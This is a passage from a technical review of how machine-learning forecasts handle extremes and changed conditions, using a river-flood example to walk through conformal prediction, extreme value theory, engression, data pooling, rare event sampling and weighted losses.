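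A river gauge reports much faster, but the town still needs enough storms to detect a bias. Suppose paving makes the forecasts 5 mm too low on storm days, and the errors on those days have a standard deviation of 10 mm. After 16 storms, the average error has a standard error of 2.5 mm, so the bias is two standard errors from zero. At four such storms a year, collecting 16 takes four years. Errors on dry days accumulate faster, but they are of little use for judging how the hillside responds to a storm.

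Larger errors do not prove that the relation has changed, either, because the kind of storm that the model always forecast badly may have become more common. Comparing the errors on old and new days with similar weather can help separate the two causes. If the forecasts are worse on the new days, either the relation or the measurements have probably changed.

Even a simple check of a model's errors can give useful warning. Google Flu Trends, for example, produced a long run of overestimates. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely and independent, the chance of ten overestimates in a row would be about 1 in 1,000. Errors in successive weeks are related, so equally strong evidence would take more weeks to gather, but detecting the problem should not have taken two years.

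### Conformal prediction

Past errors can also set the width of a range around each forecast. This is the idea of conformal prediction, which works with any model. In its simplest form:

1. Set aside some past days that the model did not train on.
2. Calculate the size of the error on each of them, $|y-f(x)|$.
3. For a 90% range with 99 such days, take the 90th smallest error. Say it is 4 mm.
4. Give each new forecast a range of 4 mm on either side, for example 16 to 24 mm for a forecast of 20 mm.

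The method guarantees 90% coverage if the old days and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the ranges are then wider.

Exchangeability fails when the process changes. After the paving, new errors tend to be larger than the old ones, so a new error is no longer equally likely to take any rank among them. If only the inputs have changed, the forecaster can give more weight to past days that resemble the new conditions, but must know accurately how much more common such days have become. This weighting cannot give a useful range for a 150 mm storm if no past day resembles it.

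Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average over all days. If great floods occur on 1% of days, the ranges can miss all of them and still reach 90% coverage by containing the flow on 90.9% of the other days.

### Ranges that adapt after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption of exchangeability and adjust the ranges as outcomes arrive. Let $\alpha$ be the share of misses that the forecaster wants, such as 0.1, and $\alpha_t$ the value used to set the range on day $t$. The range is wide enough to cover a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past errors. After each outcome, the method updates this value:

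$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it did not, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the steps. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and so widens the next range, while a hit narrows it slightly. For example, take $\gamma=0.05$ and suppose that 10% of past errors exceed 4 mm, 5.5% exceed 5 mm and 1% exceed 9 mm. To keep the example simple, these past errors stay fixed:

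| Day | $\alpha_t$ | Range around forecast | Actual error | $\text{err}_t$ | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | ±4 mm | 6 mm | 1 | 0.100 + 0.05(0.1 − 1) = 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | ±5 mm | 7 mm | 1 | 0.055 + 0.05(0.1 − 1) = 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.010 | ±9 mm | 7 mm | 0 | 0.010 + 0.05(0.1 − 0) = 0.015 |

If day 3 had also been a miss, the next value would have been −0.035. When the value is below zero, the method gives an infinite range, which is certain to contain the outcome but is useless to the town.

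The infinite range is what makes the guarantee work. It forces a hit, which pushes $\alpha_t$ back up, so $\alpha_t$ can never go below $-\gamma$. For a similar reason it can never exceed $1+\gamma$. Adding up all the updates then shows that, after $T$ days, the share of misses differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

This guarantee holds however the process changes, but it can take decades to become tight. With $\gamma=0.005$, the value that Gibbs and Candès used in their tests, and $\alpha_1=0.1$, the bound is $181/T$. After one year of daily forecasts, it allows any share of misses up to about 60%. After ten years, the share must lie between about 5% and 15%, and getting within one percentage point takes about 50 years. A larger $\gamma$ tightens the bound but makes the ranges vary more from day to day.

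In practice the method can do much better than the bound. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how strongly share prices would fluctuate, and it performed well on all 12 stocks they examined. During the 2008 financial crisis, fixed conformal ranges for the mortgage company Fannie Mae missed the true value far too often, while the adaptive ranges kept coverage close to 90%. Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over 500 trading days at a time, about two years, so the result does not show how the ranges did on the worst days of the crisis.

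*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because it covers only the average over all the forecasts. For the town, that average includes thousands of days when the river is low. A target of 90% allows about 365 misses in ten years, and every major flood could be among them. The method widens its range only after a miss, so if a record flood follows months of accurate forecasts, that day's range will suit ordinary weather.

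## Tests of methods that add assumptions

A warning that a forecast may be unreliable does not improve the forecast. To forecast the flow from a 150 mm storm when the data stop at 90 mm, a modeller has to assume something about how the relation between rain and flow continues beyond 90 mm. The methods below differ in what they assume and in how much a wrong assumption harms the forecast.

### Feature maps

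A feature map transforms the inputs before the model receives them. Aguilar and colleagues applied one to the sine curve, where their ordinary network had an error of 156% outside the training window. When they gave the same kind of network the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ instead of $x$, the error fell to 0.3%. The pair describes a point on a circle, and $x$ and $x+2\pi$ give the same point, so every test input fell among the training inputs and the network only had to interpolate.

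The map assumes that the process repeats. If the nearly identical ninth-degree polynomial had produced the data, the same forecasts would have been off by 99.8%.

In another experiment, the two candidate functions were $x^2$ and $4^{x-1}$, which are equal at 1 and 2 and stay close in between. At $x=10$, the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. A power law becomes a straight line when we take logarithms of both input and output, and an exponential does so when we take the logarithm of the output only. The researchers transformed noisy data between 1 and 2 in both ways, fitted a straight line to each version, and tested the fits from 2 to 10. The table also includes the sine curve, whose polynomial fit came from a method that looks for a short combination of powers of $x$.

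| True process | Assumed form | Error inside the training range | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sin x$ | Periodic | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| $\sin x$ | Polynomial | 0.0% | Over 9,999% |
| $x^2$ | Power law | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| $x^2$ | Exponential | 3.2% | Over 9,999% |
| $4^{x-1}$ | Exponential | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| $4^{x-1}$ | Power law | 3.1% | 99.8% |

The wrong forms fitted the training range almost as well as the right ones, or better. Outside that range, some gave far larger errors than using no map. An ordinary network without a map, trained on $x^2$, was off by only 85% because its predictions levelled off instead of growing exponentially.

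The right map helps only if the model can use it. A network given the logarithms of $x^2$ and $x$ still had an error of 83%. Logarithms bring large values closer to the training range but not into it, so the network still had to extrapolate, and it did not continue the straight line that relates the two logarithms.

Real planets gave a similar result. By Kepler's third law, a planet's year grows with its distance from its star to the power 1.5 and shrinks with the square root of the star's mass. A linear regression on the logarithms, fitted to 1,881 planets close to their stars, estimated the powers as 1.493 and −0.493. It predicted the years of 481 more distant planets with an error of 3.8%, compared with 79% for a network on the raw values and 61% for a network on the logarithms. (Astronomers often calculate a planet's distance from its year using this same law, so part of the agreement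 is built into the data.)

A map can also be partly right. On a simulated periodic function, a map with a frequency 10% too low gave a typical error of 0.258 outside the training range, compared with 0.008 for the exact map and 0.554 for no map. Inside the range it fitted slightly better than the exact map, so the fit to the training data did not reveal the mistake. In a related test with four interacting inputs, applying the exact map to only some of them gave errors of 0.50 to 0.60, worse than the 0.35 with no map.

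Some useful maps assume much less. Hospitals stain tissue samples in slightly different colours. A network trained on images from three hospitals scored only 0.75 when recognising tumours at another, on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance. Converting all images to one standard staining raised the score to 0.98. Simply standardising the colours of each image worked equally well, so the network did not need an exact model of the dyes. Both maps assume that the overall colour of an image carries no information about the tumour.

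### Conservation laws and known equations

Physical laws are better tested than guesses about the shape of a curve, but a true law does not always determine the forecast. For example, the mass-conserving LSTM underestimated the highest flows by more than the ordinary LSTM did.

Climate researchers found the same with networks that represent clouds in a climate model. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) note in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* that such networks made large errors in a warmer climate even when they obeyed conservation laws to within rounding error. Conservation of energy fixes the total heating in a column of air but not how the heating varies with height. With 30 levels, one equation leaves 29 of the 30 heating values free to vary.

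A complete equation settles more. Aguilar and colleagues simulated two reacting quantities, each of which changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt}=F-Bx_1-Rx_1x_2$$

and likewise for $x_2$. They trained models on values between 0.4 and 1.2 and tested them on values between 0 and 2. A linear regression that received the terms $1$, $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$ recovered the constants $F$, $B$ and $R$ and made no error outside the training range. A network that received the same terms was off by 17%, and one that received only $x_1$ and $x_2$ by 24%. So it is not enough to put the right terms into a network if the network can still combine them in other ways.

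The equation in this test was exactly right, which is rare. An imperfect equation can still help, as it did in Patel and Ott's hybrid, even though two constants in the equations were doubled. But its errors can also carry into the forecast, as they would in the hybrid river model if real floods grew faster than its nearly linear water stores allow.

Modellers can also build in the layout of a system without specifying equations for its behaviour. Shams Eddin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space*, gave a flood-forecasting network a map of which grid cell drains into which. Information in the network then moves only downstream, but training determines what is passed on. This improved forecasts substantially, most of all at places without a river gauge. The assumption is safe because rivers seldom change course, but it doesn't specify how much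 water a record storm will send down them.

### Hybrid weather systems

Messori and colleagues report that hybrid systems gave some of the largest and most consistent gains in their review. In most of them, a learned model corrects the output of a physics-based one:

- A network cut the error of a high-resolution rainfall forecast by 13–16%, which was worth more than a day of extra lead time.
- Another cut the error in wind gusts during storms in the northeastern United States by 47%.
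- At the Beijing Winter Olympics of 2022, a combination of learned models cut errors by 48% for temperature and 29% for wind speed over mountainous terrain.

Other systems connect a neural network directly to a physics-based model. For the floods in North China in July 2023, researchers ran a regional physics-based model using input from a global forecast. When the global forecast came from Pangu-Weather, a neural network, the regional model gave useful predictions of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when the global forecast came from a physics-based model.

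These comparisons mostly show what learning adds to a physics-based forecast, so they do not show how much physics would add to a network. The corrections come from past errors and may be wrong in weather unlike the past. According to the review, hybrid forecasts can get worse in extreme or unusual conditions, and physical constraints are largely untested for forecasts outside the training data.

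### Inputs that look familiar in a warmer climate

Beucler and colleagues looked for inputs that change little when the climate warms. Their networks predict how the air is heated and moistened by clouds, radiation and turbulence too small for a climate model's grid. Temperature and humidity, the obvious inputs, both leave the training range in a warmer climate. Near sea level, a kilogram of air can hold about 14.5 g of water vapour at 20 °C and 23.5 g at 28 °C, so a network trained in the cooler climate has never received 20 g as an input. Dividing the vapour by the maximum the air can hold gives the relative humidity, which stays between 0 and about 100% in both climates.

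*Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (2020) had already reported a test of this rescaling in a climate 4 °C warmer. Beucler and colleagues added two more rescalings, replacing temperature with the buoyancy of a rising parcel of air and dividing the heat carried by evaporation by a measure of how dry the air near the surface is. They assumed that these quantities affect heating and moistening in the same way in every climate.

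The networks were trained on simulations of an ocean-covered planet, then tested in a climate 8 °C warmer and on a planet with continents. The table gives the average squared error (in W² m⁻⁴). The last column shows results with dropout and batch normalisation, two standard training techniques that help keep a network from fitting its training data too closely.

| Training climate | Test climate | Linear regression | Network, ordinary inputs | Network, rescaled inputs | Rescaled, with both techniques |
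|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold ocean planet | The same | 288 | 172 | 169 | 198 |
| Cold ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | 759 | 2,167 | 422 | 483 |
| Cold ocean planet | Cold planet with continents | 242 | 1,098 | 297 | 224 |
| Warm ocean planet | Warm planet with continents | 507 | 1,354 | 1,241 | 567 |
| Cold planet with continents | Cold ocean planet | 299 | 247 | 312 | 229 |

In the warm climate, which the network had never trained on, the rescaled inputs cut its error by about 80%. This brought the error most of the way down to 362, the error of a network trained in that climate. Most of the improvement came from using relative humidity, which alone reduced the error in the warm tropics by a factor of five to ten.

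The results were worse when the surface changed instead of the temperature. Rescaling hardly helped when the network was trained on the warm ocean planet and tested on the warm planet with continents. In the cold climate, it made the network worse when the training and test planets were swapped. One likely reason is that evaporation over land depends on how wet the soil is as well as on the air. The rescaling of evaporation suits an ocean, and Beucler and colleagues note that it works less well over land.

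They also used a simulation 4 °C warmer than the training climate to choose among possible rescalings, though not to train the networks. This can't be done for the real climate, because there are no observations of the future. They scored each prediction separately and did not run the networks inside a climate model, where small errors can build up.

### Extreme value theory

Physical knowledge may not say how large the rarest floods are. Extreme value theory, which plays a similar role for extremes as the central limit theorem does for averages, fills this gap with the generalised Pareto distribution. If $X$ is the size of a flood and $u$ a high threshold, then

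$$P(X>x\mid X>u)\;\approx\;\left(1+\gamma\,\frac{x-u}{s}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

The scale $s$ and shape $\gamma$ are those in the earlier formula for the 100-year flood. When $\gamma$ is positive, very large floods are relatively common. When $\gamma$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-(x-u)/s}$. When $\gamma$ is negative, no flood can exceed $u-s/\gamma$.

Suppose the town's river passes 30 mm a day twice a year on average, with $s=10$ mm and $\gamma=0.1$. The 100-year flood has a yearly rate of 0.01, so one in 200 of the floods above 30 mm must exceed it. We set the right-hand side to 1/200 and solve for $x$:

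$$x=30+\frac{10}{0.1}\left(200^{0.1}-1\right)=30+100\times0.699\approx 100\text{ mm}$$

Other values of $\gamma$ give very different answers:

| Shape $\gamma$ | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 71 mm | 83 mm |
| 0 | 83 mm | 106 mm |
| 0.1 | 100 mm | 144 mm |
| 0.2 | 124 mm | 209 mm |
| 0.3 | 160 mm | 323 mm |

The town would have about 80 floods above this threshold in 40 years, which is still too few to rule out any row of the table. In a real fit, a higher shape parameter usually comes with a lower scale parameter, which offsets part of the difference, but the 1,000-year flood remains very uncertain. A lower threshold would provide more floods to fit but make the approximation less accurate.

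The theory assumes that moderately large floods and the largest ones belong to the same tail. If the river spills over its banks at 80 mm, or if the greatest floods come from a rare kind of storm, the floods between 30 and 60 mm contain little information about the largest floods. The formula still gives an answer and fits the observed floods just as well.

### Extreme values that depend on the weather

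A return level describes the river in general, but a forecaster wants to know the risk given today's weather. Engelke and colleagues review methods for estimating extreme flows given the weather. These methods first use ordinary machine learning to estimate a level that the flow exceeds fairly often in such weather, then fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the flows above it. A neural network or a random forest can set the distribution's parameters, $s$ and $\gamma$, from the weather.

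Suppose that, for today's weather, the model gives a 5% chance of more than 40 mm, with $s=8$ mm and $\gamma=0.1$. The level with a 0.1% chance is 50 times rarer, so it is

$$40+\frac{8}{0.1}\left(50^{0.1}-1\right)\approx 78\text{ mm}$$

The same idea extends conformal prediction. With 99 past errors, the standard method cannot give a finite range with more than 99% coverage, because that would require knowing about errors larger than any of the 99. A generalised Pareto tail fitted to the errors can estimate these larger values, but the method then loses its exact coverage guarantee.

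All this helps when the flow is extreme but the weather is familiar. A 150 mm storm is a new input, so the network that sets $s$ and $\gamma$ has to extrapolate like any other. For this case, Engelke and colleagues describe a method called progression, which replaces each rainfall and flow value with a score for how rare it is. Rainfall with a 1% chance of being exceeded scores 3.9, and rainfall with a 0.1% chance scores 6.2. For large inputs, theory shows that the typical flow score is often close to a straight-line function of the rain score, so the modeller can extend the line and convert the result back to millimetres. How far the line can be extended while keeping the error under control depends on the number of observations.

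When there are many inputs, another approach uses only the proportions between them. It assumes that once the inputs are large enough, increasing them all by the same factor does not change the answer. This can work for yes-or-no predictions and for quantities with an upper limit.

These methods assume that the new days come from the same distribution as the old ones, only further into its tail. They need no examples from the new conditions, but they don't help with the hillside after paving, which changes the distribution.

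### Noise that reveals what lies beyond the data

Forecasters usually regard noise as a nuisance, but Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, show that it can help with extrapolation. The usual regression model is $Y=g(X)+\eta$, where the noise $\eta$ shifts the outcome. Theirs is

$$Y=g(X+\eta)$$

where the noise shifts the input before the nonlinear function $g$ acts on it. Suppose the rain over the whole catchment can differ by up to 20 mm either way from the rain in the data. On a day listed as 90 mm, up to 110 mm may really have fallen, and the river's response to 110 mm is then in the data although the number 110 is not.

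To use this information, the model has to learn the whole distribution of outcomes, not just the average. Suppose $g$ always increases and the noise is spread evenly between −20 and 20 mm. The model can learn how large the noise is from days with less rain, because the data cover $g$ both above and below those rainfall amounts. On 90 mm days, 5% of the noise values are above 18 mm, so the flow exceeded on 5% of those days must be $g(108)$.

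Engression trains a network to produce random outcomes in this way. For each training example it draws two outcomes, $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$, and minimises the average of

$$|y-\hat y|-\tfrac12\,|\hat y-\hat y'|$$

The first part rewards outcomes close to the measured one, and the second prevents the two draws from collapsing to a single value. The average is smallest when the model's distribution matches the true one.

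Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data, this recovers $g$ up to the largest input plus the largest noise value, which is 110 mm here. The proof assumes that $g$ is nonlinear and always rises or always falls near the edge of the data, and that the noise is symmetric and does not depend on the input. Under these conditions, forecasts of the median flow are correct for up to 110 mm of rain. Forecasts of the flow with a 10% chance of being exceeded are correct only up to 94 mm of rain, because they add 16 mm of noise to the input, which brings it to the 110 mm limit. The proof would cover a 150 mm storm only if the noise could reach 60 mm.

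The independence condition may well fail for rain gauges. If a gauge sometimes reads too high and sometimes too low, its highest readings tend to be too high, so the true rainfall on days recorded as 90 mm probably averaged less than that.

If the noise in fact shifts the outcome, engression fits a straight line, at least in the simple case that Shen and Meinshausen analyse. For the curve $x+x^2$ with data only at $x=1$ and $x=2$, it gives the line $4x-2$ through the two average outcomes. At $x=4$ this line predicts 14 instead of 20, a much smaller error than that of the exponential fitted to $x^2$.

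They also tested the method on air pollution data, predicting nitrogen oxides from hydrocarbons after training on the lowest quarter of the hydrocarbon values. Its predictions stayed close to the measurements for some distance beyond the training range and then drifted. Predictions from ordinary networks of the same design scattered widely as soon as they left the range, and those from the deeper networks scattered most.

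### Supplying the missing extremes

Chang and Sapsis, who proved that missing extremes distort a model's whole distribution of outputs, propose to supply that distribution from outside. Their method, η-learning, minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)+\lambda W_1$$

The first part is the usual training error. In the second, $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of the model's outputs and a reference distribution that the modeller provides, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this distance. To compute the outputs, the model needs inputs for many days but no measured outcomes. The reference distribution could come from a physical theory, extreme value theory or data unsuitable for ordinary training.

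A test of η-learning used rainfall over the United States. A network had to turn coarse daily rainfall maps into detailed ones, given 25 years of coarse maps but matching detailed maps for only the first half-year. An ordinary network trained on that half-year missed the extremes almost entirely. With η-learning, the predicted distribution of each day's highest rainfall closely matched the true one.

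This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the reference was the true distribution from all 25 years of detailed maps. A modeller whose data lack extremes would seldom know the true distribution of those extremes.

The individual maps also got slightly worse, with the typical error rising by 8% over all days and by 9–10% on the days with the heaviest rain. The reference specifies how often extremes occur but not when or where, and in one example the network produced an extreme on a day that had none. In a smaller experiment, Chang and Sapsis trained 20 networks on a surface with one hidden peak, 2.9 units from the centre. The location of the highest point varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 4.0 units.

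Errors in the reference carry over directly to the output. When Chang and Sapsis made the assumed tail heavier in steps, the typical error of the maps rose by up to 21%. They describe the results under a hypothetical tail as scenarios, which seems right. An engineer could use them to see what a worse storm might look like, but they are not evidence that such a storm will come.

### Relations that hold in every environment

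In invariant risk minimisation, the modeller divides the training data into environments, such as regions or hospitals, and assumes that relations that hold in all of them will also hold in a new one. Training penalises a model if its final step would need a different adjustment in each environment. This should favour relations that hold everywhere, such as rain raising a river, over those that hold in only some places.

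Aguilar and colleagues point out that data from a single window do not contain such environments. The town could divide its 40-year record into decades, but the hillside was unpaved in all of them, so the old response to rain would wrongly appear invariant. Data from other rivers would help only if some of those rivers had paved catchments.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared the method with ordinary training under controlled conditions and found that, even with several environments, it often did no better. In the later Wild-Time tests, a version of it was among the methods that did not consistently beat ordinary training.

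## Tests of methods that add or renew data

A modeller can estimate how a river responds to 150 mm of rain by using data from other rivers where that much has fallen, or by simulating such a storm. If the river itself is changing, the modeller can keep the data current. The modeller still has to assume that the other rivers, the simulator or the most recent years resemble the conditions the town will face.

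### Pooling data from many places

Hydrologists usually tune a conventional model to one river basin at a time, and such models do best that way. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, found the opposite for LSTMs. They trained some networks on about ten years of data from 531 American basins together and others on each basin alone, then tested them all on a different ten years. The networks trained on all the basins were more accurate on average, and accuracy kept rising as the researchers added basins, up to the full 531. Yet of the 150 LSTM papers they surveyed from 2021–2023, 122 had trained on individual basins.

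Pooling also raised the limit that an LSTM's weights set on its output. In the test years, more than 6,000 measured flows, or about 12 per basin, were above the limit of the network trained only on the basin where they were measured. Only 10 flows across all basins were above the pooled network's limit. Network size may explain part of this difference, since the pooled network had 256 units and the single-basin ones had 8 to 32, and Baste and colleagues found that extra units also raise the limit. A higher limit does not guarantee a better flood forecast. Pooling only slightly improved the timing of predicted flood peaks and the share of peaks that the model caught.

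On average, networks trained on groups of similar basins did worse than the network trained on all 531, though they did better than networks trained on random groups of the same size. Networks trained on smaller groups did better than the full network in some basins, but Kratzert and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which ones.

A modeller can also train a network on many rivers and then continue training it on the river of interest, which is called fine-tuning. Ryd and Nearing (2025), in *Fine Flood Forecasts*, trained networks on 6,375 basins around the world and fine-tuned them separately for 159 of those basins.

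| Training data | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| The one basin only | 0.541 | 0.358 |
| All 6,375 basins | 0.583 | 0.473 |
| All basins, then fine-tuning on the one | 0.625 | 0.541 |

Fine-tuning helped most where the pooled network had done badly, but it made forecasts worse in 22% of the combinations of basin and starting network. If the local data contain no extreme floods, fine-tuning could also weaken what the network has learned about them from other basins, and a higher median score would not reveal this loss.

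### When another place is a fair substitute

A flood on another river can substitute for one the town has never had if water reaches both rivers in the same way and the model's inputs describe the differences that matter, such as slope and soil. If two catchments have identical inputs but only one has a layer of clay that sheds water, the model will predict something between the two responses for both.

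Because the climate is changing, modellers have reason to seek data from warmer rivers as well as from larger floods. In *Assessing the adequacy of traditional hydrological models for climate change impact studies*, Martel, Brissette and colleagues (2025) studied 148 catchments in northeastern North America with average temperatures between 0.5 and 11.1 °C. They trained one LSTM on these catchments and another on these plus 1,000 others, most of them warmer, with averages of up to 21.8 °C. The LSTM trained on more catchments was more accurate on past flows.

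Future flows are unknown, so the researchers used present-day rivers to test the models' projections. For every catchment and each of 22 climate projections, they searched the 1,000 extra catchments for the ten that best matched the catchment's size and its projected temperature and rainfall. They compared the projected seasonal pattern of flow with the average pattern on those ten rivers. The larger LSTM came closest to that average, the smaller one was second, and four conventional models did worse.

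This gives the larger LSTM an unfair advantage, because it was trained on the same rivers that served as the standard. The smaller LSTM had no such advantage over the conventional models, so its second place is better evidence, though the differences were small. The test concerned average flows. Martel and colleagues think conventional models may still be better for extreme events, because the training data probably contain too few of them.

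A network can also learn about warm climates from other places but fail to apply that knowledge when the local weather warms. *HydroTuring* tested a flood-forecasting LSTM with warmer weather while keeping the fixed facts about the catchment, including its average climate, the same. Predicted runoff fell, as it should, but in three of five runs it fell by less than the test required. It fell further when the fixed climate facts changed along with the weather, so part of what the network had learned about climate was tied to the description of the place. Updating that description may not be right, because it treats a newly warmed catchment like one that has always been warm, whereas soils and forests may take decades to adjust.

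### Rare event sampling

If no river or weather station has recorded the extreme, a physics-based model can simulate it, but waiting for rare events to appear by chance is expensive. A thousand simulated summers will contain a 1,000-year heatwave only about once. Rare event sampling spends the computing time on the simulations that look most likely to produce one:

1. Start many runs of the simulator from slightly different weather.
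2. Pause them after a while and score each run by how likely it seems to reach the extreme.
3. Clone the runs with high scores and drop most of those with low scores.
4. Give each clone a small change, so that the copies drift apart, and continue.
5. Repeat this several times, keeping track of how much each run should count in the final probability.

Suppose 100 runs have reached the middle of summer and 10 of them look promising. Each promising run has a 10% chance of ending in an extreme heatwave and the others have none, so we would expect one heatwave. We then replace each promising run with nine copies that each count as 1/9 of a run, and keep 10 of the other 90 runs, which each count as 9. There are still 100 runs, with a total weight of 100. About nine of the 90 copies will end in a heatwave. Their total weight is $9\times\frac19=1$, so the estimated probability is still 1%, but there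 are now about nine heatwaves to study instead of one.

The weights keep the probability estimate unbiased even if the score is poor. If one of the 10 neglected runs unexpectedly produced a heatwave, it would count as nine. But a poor score makes the estimate erratic, and a small sample may miss the important runs altogether.

The usual score is the current value of the quantity of interest, such as today's temperature. This works for a hot season but not for a week-long heatwave, because the temperature in mid-July is a poor guide to the first week of August. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) instead based the score on forecasts from a neural network, which they trained on 100 simulated years from PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model. At each pause, the network made 100 quick forecasts from every run,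 and the run's score was the average forecast temperature for the target week.

They started 400 runs on 2 July and targeted a hot week from 1 August over France or the US Midwest. They paused the runs every five days but began cloning only in the second half of July, when the runs had spread out. The expected number of copies rose exponentially with the score. At the first cloning, a run with a rescaled score one unit higher received about $e^{1.6}\approx 5$ times as many copies.

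PlaSim is cheap enough that the researchers could also simulate 50,000 summers without any cloning and use them as the true answer.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| 400 ordinary PlaSim runs | Accurate up to a return period of about 50 years |
| 400 runs, scored by current temperature | Levelled off beyond about 100 years, as if heatwaves had an upper limit |
| 400 runs, scored by the network's forecasts | Accurate up to 50,000 years |
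| 50,000 runs of the network alone | Wrong even for return periods of about ten years |
| Extreme value theory fitted to 400 ordinary runs | Range contained the true answer, but was up to four times as wide at around 10,000 years |

The network was biased in both the average and the variability of the heat, so it could not estimate the probabilities on its own. When used as a guide, it only had to rank the runs, and PlaSim then simulated the heatwaves. This seems a good use for a network that cannot extrapolate reliably, because its errors add computing time instead of making the answer wrong.

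For a heatwave with a return period of 10,000 years, the method was more than 100 times as efficient as ordinary simulation by most measures. The one exception was the precision of the estimated probability for France, for which the gain peaked at about 25 times and fell to 10 for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues think sampling error probably explains the fall. They tested the method in an unchanging climate and did not examine whether PlaSim's heatwaves are as frequent as real ones.

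### The Gray Swan Factory

Another way to find an extreme is to start from real weather and calculate which small changes would have produced the extreme. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, did this with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic to Canada in September 2022. They looked for changes that would have made Fiona turn west and strike the East Coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012.

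They used NeuralGCM, the hybrid weather model, because a computer can work backwards through it and calculate how each starting value affects the forecast. They defined a loss that was low if the air pressure near Sandy's landfall was very low two days later. The loss also penalised large changes to the starting weather and changes that produced noise in the first hour. Then they adjusted the starting weather 1,000 times, each time in the direction that reduced the loss. (This is how a network is trained, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.)

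Without changes, the model forecast a storm near Nova Scotia with a central pressure of 976 hPa. With them, the storm turned west and reached 919 hPa off the mid-Atlantic coast, deeper than Sandy's 940 hPa. The important changes were to a dip in the jet stream that merged with the hurricane. When the researchers kept only those changes, the storm still reached 954 hPa near the coast, but when they kept only the changes to the hurricane, the forecast was much like the original. The same method turned four other hurricanes into Sandy-like storms of 922 to 936 hPa.

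The method gives no probability for the storms it produces, so the plausibility of the altered Fiona has to be judged from other evidence. None of 1,000 forecasts with random, similarly sized changes to the starting weather came close to it. The air in the altered jet stream was about as cold as the coldest that weather balloons have measured over Virginia at that time of year since the early 1960s. The storm's strength also depended on how heavily the loss penalised changes to the starting weather, a setting that Hakim and Agrawal call arbitrary. With a penalty ten times as large, the pressure fell only to 950 hPa, and with no penalty it fell to 896 hPa.

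The model's grid was also too coarse to show the core of a hurricane. During those two days the real Fiona had a pressure of about 930 to 935 hPa, but the storm in the unaltered forecast was far weaker, at 976 to 990 hPa. This may be why changes to the hurricane seemed to matter so little.

### What simulated extremes inherit

Simulated extremes fill a gap in the data, but they contain any errors the simulator makes. If PlaSim's 1,000-year heatwave is 3 °C too cool, rare event sampling will estimate that wrong temperature very precisely, and a network trained on the results will learn it. More simulated data would not reveal the error, because they would contain it too.

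A search for the worst possible storm will also find any weather that makes the model exaggerate a storm's strength, just as a search can find images that a classifier mislabels. Hakim and Agrawal therefore ran the altered weather through two higher-resolution versions of NeuralGCM, whose learned parts had been trained separately. These gave 927 and 929 hPa, so the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one network. But all three versions have the same general design and were trained on ERA5, so a physics-based model that can resolve a hurricane's core would be a stronger test.

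The two studies show that extreme events can be manufactured with few resources, but neither trained a forecasting network on them, so neither shows that they improve forecasts. *Spatiotemporal forecasting of snow water equivalent* shows that simulated data can help in some cases. It describes models of the water stored in snow, trained with output from Crocus, a physics-based snow model. For stations left out of training, adding Crocus simulations as extra training examples cut the error by 42% compared with a model trained only on measurements, and by 22% compared with Crocus itself. For years left out of training, however, giving the model Crocus's output for those years as an input worked better.

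### Giving rare cases more weight

If the data contain some extremes but too few to affect the average error, a modeller can make each one count for more in the loss. This can distort the forecast. Suppose the true chance of a flood is $p$, and a network that predicts probabilities trains with flood days weighted $w$ times as heavily as other days. Its best prediction is then

$$q=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

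With $p=1\%$ and $w=10$, the network will give a 9.2% chance of a flood. Copying every flood day ten times in the training data has the same effect. The modeller can correct the inflated probability by solving the formula for $p$, but only if the network has learned $q$ accurately. A deterministic forecast has no such simple correction. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (Hakvoort, François and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Hess and Boers in which a weighted loss improved forecasts of extremes but produced more false alarms.

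Moderate weights seem to give most of the benefit. In tuning tests for the regional weather model HRRRCast, *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* found that extra weight improved forecasts of heavy rain and strong radar echoes. A maximum weight of three generally worked best for radar echoes, and raising it to five added little for rain. Some systems for very short-range forecasts use weights of up to 800. According to the paper, strong weighting can improve scores for extremes while making the overall distribution of forecasts less realistic.

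Another option is to weight the values being forecast instead of the days. Hakvoort and colleagues trained models to turn a physics-based wind forecast for Dutch weather stations into probabilities. They used a proper score like the one Van Velthoven and colleagues used for record-breaking weather, but theirs covers all wind speeds and gives more weight to errors at high speeds.

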